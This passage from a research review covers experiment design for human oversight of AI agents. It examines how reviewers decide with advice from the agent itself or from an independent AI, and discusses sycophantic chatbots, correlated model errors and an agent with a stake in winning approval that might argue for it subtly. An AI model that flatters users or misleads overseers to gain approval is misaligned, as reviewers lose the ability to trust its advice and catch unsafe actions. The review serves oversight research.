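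A single value of c does not adequately describe decisions made with an advisor. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who has a useful warning system should use two thresholds, refusing more readily after a warning and less readily without one, so a shift in c after advice is not in itself a mistake. The experimenter should report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates separately for cases where the advisor recommended approval and cases where it recommended refusal. Otherwise, an advisor that makes people refuse the right cases could look the same as one that makes them refuse at random.

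### What the errors cost

To compare two arrangements when one has fewer misses and the other fewer needless refusals, the experimenter needs to put a price on each error. If p is the share of unsafe cases, the expected cost per case is

p × C_miss × (unsafe approval rate) + (1 − p) × C_refuse × (1 − legitimate approval rate)

Suppose a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10. If half of all cases are unsafe, as in the experiment of Hossain and colleagues, their pooled rates give an average loss per case of 2.79 with the conventional prompt and 1.28 with the consequence view. If only 1% are unsafe, the conventional prompt has the lower loss, 0.14 compared with 0.16, because the consequence view's extra refusals of safe actions outweigh the misses it prevents. The two interfaces have equal losses when about 1.9% of cases are unsafe.

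With either interface, volunteers incurred a higher average penalty than someone who ignored the evidence, so these results don't show that reviewers of rare dangers do better with less information. Refusing everything gives an average penalty of 0.50 per case when half the cases are unsafe, and approving everything gives 0.10 when 1% are. The volunteers approved too readily for the first situation and refused too readily for the second, which is unsurprising because they weren't paid according to these penalties.

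The best threshold depends on how common unsafe cases are and on the costs of the errors, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Under the equal-spread assumption, it is

c = ln[(1 − p) × C_refuse / (p × C_miss)] / d′

For people using the consequence view, this gives a criterion of −1.30 when half the cases are unsafe and +1.29 when 1% are. With these criteria and the same d′, their loss would fall to 0.40 and 0.08 respectively, compared with 0.48 and just under 0.10 for the conventional prompt. The consequence view would therefore be better in both situations. It looked worse for rare dangers because of the criterion people used with it, which instructions or payment might change.

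All these comparisons assume that error rates measured when half the cases were unsafe would stay the same if unsafe cases were rare, which is doubtful. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Misses became less frequent and false alarms more frequent as cancerous cells became more common. Taking a majority vote among seven students did not help when cancerous cells were rarest, and apparently raised the miss rate, because the average student was already more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to identify it.

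Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe action would probably refuse fewer safe actions than the volunteers did and approve more unsafe ones. Some of this change is sensible, because a person who knows that danger is rare should need stronger evidence before refusing. The existing data don't show whether the consequence view would then lead to better or worse decisions than the conventional prompt. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary the share of unsafe actions.

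### Reliance on advice

Error rates show whether an advisor improves decisions, and measures of reliance help explain why. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Eight studies reported how often people then switched, and eight reported how often the final decision agreed with the advice.

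Neither figure measures whether people were right to follow the advice. Agreement is also high whenever people and the advisor would have reached the same answer separately. Some researchers therefore measure agreement with wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. But a person who was about to approve an unsafe system, and whose advisor also recommends approval, counts as over-reliant even though the advice changed nothing.

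Two further measures consider only cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the advisor's answer, among those where they were at first wrong and the advisor was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, among those where they were at first right and the advisor was wrong.

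Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both need to be high. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows that one can rise while the other falls. Its 348 participants made 50 predictions each, some with advice from three AIs at once. When the task was to predict a person's income, relative AI reliance was 0.90 if the three AIs agreed and 0.46 if one dissented, but relative self-reliance was only 0.21 if they agreed and 0.60 if one dissented. Participants switched to the AIs' unanimous answer in 90% of the cases where it was right and in 79% of those where it was wrong. They switched more when the AIs agreed, but were not much better at deciding when to switch. The study did not assign agreement at random, so the cases on which the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways.

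These measures need a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer is right in 70% of cases and the advisor in 80%, and their errors are independent. In a set of 12 cases, there will be fewer than two on average where the reviewer is right and the advisor is wrong, which is too few to estimate that person's self-reliance. The measures also treat all errors alike. In a safety experiment, researchers should calculate the measures separately for safe and unsafe cases, because an advisor that talks people into approving something unsafe does more harm than one that talks them into refusing something safe.

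"Appropriate reliance" sometimes means something other than these two measures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with car listings, it means that the final decision was correct, which is the same as accuracy when there are two possible answers and the advice is fixed. The experiment also divides decisions into following correct advice, following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. This division does not require participants to answer before seeing the advice, so researchers can also use it when participants see the evidence and the advice together.

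If participants give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the advisor's estimate as a fraction of the gap between it and their own first estimate. Small gaps can produce extreme values. Someone who says 50, hears 51 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the gap is under five units and limits the weight to between 0 and 1. This gave a weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI, while fitting a single weight to the pooled forecasts gave 0.55, so the estimate depends on the method. The weight of advice also does not show whether the decision changed. If the threshold for refusal is a 9% chance of danger, someone who moves from 5% to 10% after an advisor says 30% switches from approval to refusal with a weight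 of only 0.2. Someone who moves from 30% to 70% after an advisor says 80% has a weight of 0.8 but would have refused anyway.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates whether people rely on an AI as they should by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. It defines reliance as the probability that people follow the AI when its answer differs from their own. It then measures how much they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

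Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 50 of them, the evidence suggests that the AI is 90% likely to be right, and in the other 50 that it is 30% likely to be right. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only in the first 50 and get 80 cases right on average. Someone who follows the AI in 70 cases could still average 72 by choosing those cases well, but would average 54 by picking them at random. Of the 26 correct decisions lost between the ideal and random picking, 8 are due to following the AI too often and 18 to following it in the wrong cases.

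Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it was what Guo and colleagues call "discrimination loss", which came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. General warnings to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good. Discrimination here means telling good advice from bad, whereas d′ concerns telling unsafe cases from safe ones.

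The difficulty is working out what the ideal decision-maker would do. If every case is a different text, the data contain no repeated cases that would show how reliable the AI is on each type, and the ideal decision-maker's estimated performance can be higher than anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. Experimenters who write their own cases have an easier task because they can decide in advance how often the advisor will be wrong on each type of case.

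Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use a simpler standard. Their participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that statements rated 95% likely to be true were true 95% of the time, so anyone who followed such a rating would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than if they had followed it, so they should have relied on it more. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. The standard works only if the advisor's probabilities are calibrated, which may not be true of an AI system advising on its own safety.

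### Confidence, time and workload

A reviewer who is unsure can ask for another test or a second opinion, but one who is wrong and confident will probably do neither. Experimenters therefore often ask participants to estimate the probability that their decision was correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while always saying 50% gives 0.25.

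In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the Brier score fell from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.164 with the full log and 0.143 with the consequence view. The researchers describe the difference between the last two as better calibration, but it may only reflect fewer errors. If everyone using an interface had reported its average accuracy as their confidence every time, the scores would have been 0.216, 0.174 and 0.155, almost the same decline. To measure calibration itself, researchers need to compare average confidence with average accuracy, or check whether decisions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

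An average can hide the errors that matter most. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose work was sometimes faulty. People readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when a fault passed those checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. An experiment on advisors should therefore report confidence separately for misses, because a confident reviewer is unlikely to go back and correct them.

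Time and workload determine whether people could use an arrangement every day. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt, 38.6 with the full log and 33.2 with the consequence view. Average scores on a standard questionnaire about mental demand and effort were 27.3, 44.3 and 43.0 respectively. Organising the facts in the consequence view seems to have saved a few seconds compared with the full log, but people still found the work demanding. At 60 approvals a day, the consequence view would take about 17 minutes longer than the conventional prompt, and over several weeks some users might stop reading.

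However, spending more time on a case does not necessarily mean checking it more carefully. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues observed stayed busy with generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An advisor that makes people spend longer on a case may be prompting them to check the evidence, or may just be giving them more to read. To find out which, experimenters can record whether participants opened the log entry that determines the correct decision and ask them afterwards what the action would have done.

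## Separating who advises from what the advice says

Suppose people approve 30% of unsafe actions after hearing from the agent that proposed them, and 20% after hearing from another AI. With random assignment, the experimenter can conclude that changing the advisor caused the difference, but not why. The agent may have argued more persuasively, or it may have been wrong more often. An organisation that plans to use exactly these two systems may not need to know the reason. But developers replace their models every few months, and without knowing the reason, the organisation can't predict whether the result will hold after the next update.

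"Advisor type" combines at least five things:

- The label is what participants learn about the source of the advice, such as "the agent itself" or "an independent AI".
- The wording includes tone, length and the choice of arguments.
- The accuracy is how often the recommendation is right, and in which cases it is wrong.
- The information is the evidence the advisor had, which may include more than the participant can see.
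- The stake is whatever the advisor, or the company behind it, gains from one decision rather than the other.

These five factors change together in ordinary use. An agent that explains its own command has a label that may arouse suspicion and a record of earlier steps, and it may also have a goal it can reach only if the user approves the command. To attribute a difference in decisions to one factor, the experimenter has to hold the other four fixed.

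### The same text under another label

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the advisor's label by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who it is attributed to. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used this design with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Some participants saw an icon of a person beside the advice and others saw a computer, and the researchers told both groups that the advisor was right 80% of the time. People acted on the advice more often when it carried the AI label, except in the sarcasm task, where they acted on it more often when it carried the human label.

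These differences followed what people believed about the source. Between 62% and 67% of participants thought an AI would do better than the average person at the first three tasks, while 80% thought the average person would be better at detecting sarcasm. So the AI label has no general effect that experimenters could carry over to safety decisions. They need to ask participants how good they think each advisor is. A label effect measured this year may also fade or reverse as opinions of AI change.

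An experiment with a single text also shows only what the label does to that text. Suppose an experimenter collects advice from an agent and from an independent AI, shows each text under each label, and finds these (invented) unsafe approval rates:

| Author of the advice | Labelled "independent AI" | Labelled "the agent itself" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 20% | 24% |
| The agent | 34% | 30% |

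People here give less weight to text labelled as the agent's, which makes their decisions worse when the text is sound and better when it is misleading. An experimenter who used only the independent AI's text would conclude that the agent's label raises unsafe approvals by 4 percentage points, while one who used only the agent's text would conclude that it lowers them by 4. Averaged over both texts, the label has no effect. Detecting this pattern requires a factorial design, which pairs every text with every label.

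A company using the table to choose which AI to consult needs to compare 20% with 30%, because the difference between them is the effect of the whole advisor as deployed. A designer deciding whether the approval screen should name the author of an explanation needs the differences within each row, which are the effects of the label.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) reports an experiment with 285 US adults that varied the text of the advice and its label separately. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), by the same researchers, gives further details and evidently reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result. Each participant read four short stories about a financial decision, such as whether to buy travel insurance. The advice was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner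 or an online forum. ChatGPT wrote the AI version, and the researchers rewrote it by hand in the other two styles, keeping the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. The labels were correct for 100 participants, wrong for 93 and absent for 92.

Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Those who saw no label still rated the planner's style higher on eight measures, so the wording alone produced much of the difference. Correct labels added little. Compared with no label, an "expert" label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by about 0.23 standard deviations, and an "AI" label had no clear effect on any of the main groups of ratings. False labels sometimes had larger effects. Participants rated the overall quality of the AI's text 0.47 standard deviations higher under an expert label than under none,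 though the researchers present this comparison as descriptive.

Holding the content fixed was difficult. A majority of three annotators, who didn't know the intended styles, judged that all eight stories kept the recommendation and the key facts. But they flagged extra information that might matter in five of them, mostly in the forum versions. The planner's advantage may also come partly from careful human editing, since the researchers crafted that version by hand, while ChatGPT drafted the AI's. The researchers collected only ratings, not financial decisions, and had checked the advice for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a professional tone makes people follow advice they should reject.

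### Different text from the same source

The opposite approach keeps the source constant and changes what it writes. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this by editing a chatbot's instructions. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from sharing money with a stranger to working out a tax bill. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one whose instructions also asked it to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants didn't know that the instructions differed.

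Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this gap to 59 points. Yet chatting with the ordinary version moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, and their choices were not clearly closer together or further apart than with no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected AI advice to push people's choices further apart.

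This result required a group without a chat. Comparing only the two chatbots would have shown that extra sycophancy does some harm, and readers might well have inferred that people should avoid sycophantic advisors altogether. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chats outweighed the flattery. But their design can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of argument selection, because the instruction changed both. An experimenter could separate them by writing the messages in advance and crossing flattering and neutral phrasing with balanced and one-sided arguments.

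### Matching accuracy and evidence

Two advisors with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of error, so the experimenter needs to match them separately on safe and unsafe cases. The strictest way is to have both advisors judge a large pool of cases and keep only those where they gave the same recommendation, some right and some wrong. Any remaining difference in people's decisions must then come from the wording, the label or the stake. But this discards every case where the advisors disagreed, which is where the choice between them matters most. A matched experiment estimates how people would respond to two equally accurate advisors, but it doesn't show which advisor leads to fewer errors in practice, because one may be more accurate than the other.

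The design should also control for the evidence each advisor has. An agent usually has a log of its own earlier steps, while an outside AI may have only the case file, so comparing the two mixes the effect of having the log with the effect of being the agent. To separate these effects, the experimenter can add a second outside AI that also receives the log. The difference between the two outside AIs then measures the effect of having the log, and the difference between the agent and the outside AI with the log measures the effect of everything else. This works only for evidence that the experimenter can copy, so it can't control for any access the agent may have to its own workings that the log doesn't record.

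### Comparing whole advisors

Some experiments deliberately let the content of the advice vary with the type of advisor. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and carried out the winner's decision with real money. Participants first discussed the choice with an LLM or another participant, or received no advice. The analysis covered 572 people, about 150 of whom were advisors.

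The LLM and the human advisors behaved very differently. The LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, and the humans did so in 47%. Participants rated the LLM as more trustworthy by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. However, there were no statistically significant differences in average donations, which were £25.80 after advice from the LLM, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice.

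This doesn't show that people ignore advice. When the advisors suggested an amount, the LLM's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so even people who followed every suggestion would have donated about the same with either. LLM advice could also have had a sizeable effect compared with no advice, since the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −£10 to +£1. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advice, because only people in the advice conditions stated a preference before the chat.

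The content of advice is also harder to control in live conversation. When asked directly how to split the £97, the LLM gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested giving much less. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the person it was advising. Experimenters can't fully match what two adaptive advisors say, so they have to either fix the text in advance or accept that the experiment measures the effect of the whole exchange.

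None of the finance, donation or sycophancy studies tested AI safety decisions. Participants did not have to approve or refuse an AI system, and there were no unsafe cases to miss. The designs are useful here, but we can learn little from their effect sizes about how a reviewer decides whether to let an agent delete a file.

### Independence is a matter of errors

An independent AI is useful as a check only if it catches what the person would miss. Suppose that out of 100 unsafe cases, the person misses 30 and the AI misses 20. If their errors are statistically independent, the AI catches 24 of the person's 30 misses on average, and both miss the other 6. If all of the AI's misses are among the person's, the AI catches only 10 and both miss 20, though the AI's accuracy is the same.

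Researchers summarise the overlap with a correlation coefficient, φ, which is 0 when errors are independent. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates,

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

In this example complete overlap corresponds to a φ of 0.76. The coefficient can't reach 1 because the two miss rates differ.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They compared the majority answers of three human raters with those of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. With the miss rates above, the advisor and judge would both miss 13.5% of unsafe cases at a correlation of 0.41 and 17% at 0.60. The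 humans and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because hard cases are hard for everyone. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different developers, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both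 got wrong.

Those models are now old, but the pattern appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Instructing a model to think differently doesn't reliably help either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts meant to make a model's forecasting errors run opposite to people's, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

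An advisor from the evaluated system's own family may also share the errors that made the system unsafe. If the agent misread "archive" as "delete", the advisor may do the same and judge the command harmless. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. Hiding the system's name from the grader would prevent favouritism triggered by the name, but would not remove the shared errors.

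A safety experiment should measure how often each advisor makes the same errors as unaided participants, and how often it makes the same errors as the system being evaluated. It could compare a sibling of that system with an unrelated advisor of equal overall accuracy, and check whether people miss more unsafe cases when the sibling advises them.

Measuring the overlap in errors precisely takes many cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit for hospitals that scores clinicians and a model on the same patients. In their example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that threshold.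 A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Errors are more common in deliberately difficult safety cases, so fewer cases are needed, but a few dozen can reveal only a large overlap.

The advisor and participant can also stop being independent once they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a medical trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Experimenters should therefore record the advice before the advisor learns what the participant thinks. The advice can also influence the participant. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' raters were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, although the study didn't establish that the suggestions caused the drop.

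People may not account for overlap between an AI's information and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat the overlapping information as new. In the model, they do worse with the AI than without it under some conditions, because they count the same evidence twice.

### An advisor with a stake

The evaluated system is the advisor most likely to benefit from approval. An agent needs approval to finish its task, and its developer may profit from a release. The obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer about these interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure.

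Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener with a less accurate estimate. People generally discounted biased advice less than they should have, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisors who had disclosed felt morally free to exaggerate, and had a strategic reason to do so if they expected the listener to discount their advice. Disclosure hurts the listener when it increases the exaggeration more than the discount. If an advisor inflates an estimate by 10 and the listener takes off 4, the listener ends up 6 too high. If disclosure raises the inflation to 18 and the discount to 8, the listener ends up 10 too high despite being more sceptical.

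Later work partly supports this and partly limits it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on the strategic and moral reasons for exaggeration. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments showing that disclosure can reduce trust in the advice and still increase compliance, because people feel obliged to satisfy the advisor's interest. Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that disclosure works best in laboratory studies where the advisor's lying is unrealistically obvious. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) argues that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients and have reputations to protect.

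All of this research concerns human advisors. A language model may not exaggerate more after a disclosure, and people may feel no duty to please it. But the findings still affect the design, because if the experimenter writes the advice in advance and then adds a warning about the advisor's stake, the warning can change only how participants respond. To test whether disclosure also changes the advice, the experimenter has to tell a live advisor that the participant knows about its stake before it writes the advice.

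It is also hard to know whether an AI system has a stake at all. Experimenters can create one by instructing the advisor to win approval, much as the consultancy protocol assigns an advisor an answer to defend. They can give other participants an advisor instructed to help them decide correctly, and in each group tell only some participants which instruction their advisor received. The result applies to an advisor that follows such an instruction, but a system that acquired a similar aim during training might pursue it more subtly.

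### False labels and honest alternatives

Half of the cells in the table of texts and labels require deceiving the participant, who reads one advisor's words under the other's name. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a similar deception when they labelled the average answer of about 50 people as an AI's advice. Ethics boards often allow this if the risk is small and the researchers explain the truth afterwards, as Kapadia and colleagues did in a debriefing. The explanation matters more than usual in a safety experiment, because a participant who reviews AI systems for a living might otherwise leave with a false idea of how reliable a real product is.

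Deception can also harm other researchers, since participants who have learned that labels may be false will doubt true ones. Maier and colleagues told everyone that their study involved no deception. Everyone advised by the LLM believed it was an LLM, but only 64% of those advised by a human believed their advisor was human. The rest may have met deceptive studies before, or may expect to find AI everywhere online. Most of the results stayed the same when the researchers excluded the doubters. However, excluding them could bias the comparison, because belief wasn't randomly assigned and people may have found it easier to believe that an advisor was human if the advisor chatted well. Experimenters should ask everyone at the end who they thought had advised them, and still report the comparison between the groups as assigned.

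Experimenters can often avoid false labels. They can omit the label, as Jones and co-authors did with human and LLM advisors, which measures the effect of the text without telling participants anything false. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not how. To measure the effect of a label honestly, an experimenter can show the agent's explanations to an independent AI and keep only those that the independent AI endorses as its own advice. "The agent recommends this" and "an independent AI recommends this" are then both true, and each participant reads one of them. This design covers only advice on which both AIs agree, so it can't show whether a label protects people from misleading arguments that only the agent would make. To study those arguments, the experimenter has to either use a false label and debrief participants or compare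 the two advisors as they are.

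## Evidence alone compared with advice from an independent AI

An advisor is useful only if people make fewer or less serious errors with its advice than with the evidence alone. That comparison is fair only if both groups see the same evidence. Suppose an independent AI reads an agent's full log and tells the user to refuse a command because last night's backup failed. If unadvised users never saw the log, the advised users may do better simply because they know about the backup. The interfaces tested by Hossain and colleagues suggest that extra facts can reduce unsafe approvals even without a recommendation. A third group that sees the log entry but no recommendation would separate the two effects. Comparing this group with users who saw neither gives the effect of the fact, and comparing it with the advised users gives the effect of the recommendation.

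*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) used a fuller version of this design. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Every participant saw the same 20 personal characteristics. One group saw nothing else, while three others also saw an AI's estimate, its evidence for and against a high income, or both. A fifth group could open the evidence by clicking a button. Kornowicz expected this group to do best but found no significant improvement, and participants engaged little with the evidence. Because each participant made only four estimates, individual scores depended heavily on luck.

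The evidence in this experiment showed which characteristics had raised or lowered the AI's estimate, but it contained no new facts. A participant who weighed the characteristics that raised the estimate against those that lowered it could roughly guess the estimate. What researchers call evidence may therefore already contain much of a recommendation.

### Finding, criticising and judging

An AI can find or highlight evidence, criticise a claim, or give a verdict, and many studies test these kinds of help together. In the backup example, the AI could show the user the log entry, point out that nothing in the log supports the agent's claim to have saved a second copy, or just say "refuse".

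An AI that finds evidence may leave out the decisive entry, and the user won't know that anything is missing. A critic asked to look for faults may find some even in a safe proposal, so an experiment with only unsafe cases would overstate the critic's value. A verdict without reasons gives the user no argument to check. If people make fewer errors with an advisor that does all three, the experimenter can't tell which part helped, or whether one part did harm that the others outweighed.

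OpenAI researchers were testing model-written critiques as an aid to human evaluators by 2022. Jain, Bridgers and co-authors at Google DeepMind write that OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that critiques computer code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

### Misleading predictions in intensive care

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at the university. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked with no AI help, with annotations highlighting relevant data, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient needed emergency care, or with both the annotations and the prediction. All versions included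 the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, so the prediction was not a substitute for missing facts.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change this. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so highlighting can mislead people even without a prediction.

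These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI, not a change in the number of mistakes. Suppose, using invented ratings, that unaided participants give emergency patients an average of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction makes performance 100% worse, concern for an emergency patient falls by 4 points to 3, the usual rating for a non-emergency patient. At 120% worse, it falls to 2.2. A correct prediction that improves performance by 60% raises the rating to 9.4.

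The published ranges also describe the AI's best and worst predictions, not its average effect. If every prediction were one or the other, with an effect at the midpoint of its range, the AI would do more harm than good once about 36% of its predictions were misleading. That is a high error rate, but the calculation treats all changes in concern as equally important, and overlooking an emergency usually does more damage than checking on a healthy patient. The AI's misleading predictions also did harm where nurses least needed help, because it performed poorly on cases they handled easily on their own.

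Rayo attributes much of the effect to the display, where a solid red bar showed the prediction and overwhelmed the annotations. According to Ohio State University, participants followed inaccurate predictions even when the accompanying data did not support them. A less prominent prediction might have had less influence. Most participants were students, and participants recorded only their concern, so we don't know how many patients experienced nurses would have failed to treat.

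### Quotations and verdicts in fact-checking

Google DeepMind's experiment divided the help into smaller parts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted useful passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of outputs that agreed as its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time.

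The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less. It was right on only 60.5% of them, so people could still improve on its answers. Ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One unaided group had to do its own research online, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The unaided group was right 69.3% of the time, and a group that saw the search results and quotations was right 73.3% of the time. No other group did significantly better than the unaided group.

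When the fact-checker judged a sentence correctly, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that may be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

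The 4-point improvement with quotations measures the value of having an AI search the web, because the unaided raters had to find their own sources. To measure the effect of the reasoning and verdict, we need to compare raters who saw only the search results and quotations with those who saw everything. Both groups had the same evidence, but the second did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen sentences the AI was unsure about, which put the verdict at a disadvantage. When an AI is nearly always right, following its verdict could well improve decisions.

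As raters gained practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the harder sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate. In this later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. The evidence-alone group therefore has to work at the same time as the advised groups and have as much practice, or gains from practice will be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

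Shi and colleagues examined decisions closer to those of a safety reviewer. On a set of unsafe agent plans, the majority vote of three raters was correct 89.7% of the time without help. It was correct 81.2% of the time when raters saw a model's top candidate answers with reasons, and 84.9% of the time when a model split the task into parts and suggested answers where it was confident.

Accuracy on safe plans rose with both kinds of help, so raters may have become more willing to approve plans rather than worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. The differences are also only observational. In other tasks, hiding which answer the model preferred did little to protect people from its mistakes. In a lie-detection task, raters who picked from the list of candidate answers chose the right one only 11% of the time when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right.

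### A screener that referred every overreaching action

An independent AI can also decide which actions a person needs to review. Yan tested this in August 2026, using the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's task. A language model read the task and a neutral description of each action, then either allowed the action or referred it to the user without a recommendation. It allowed eight actions and referred 10, including all seven that went beyond the task.

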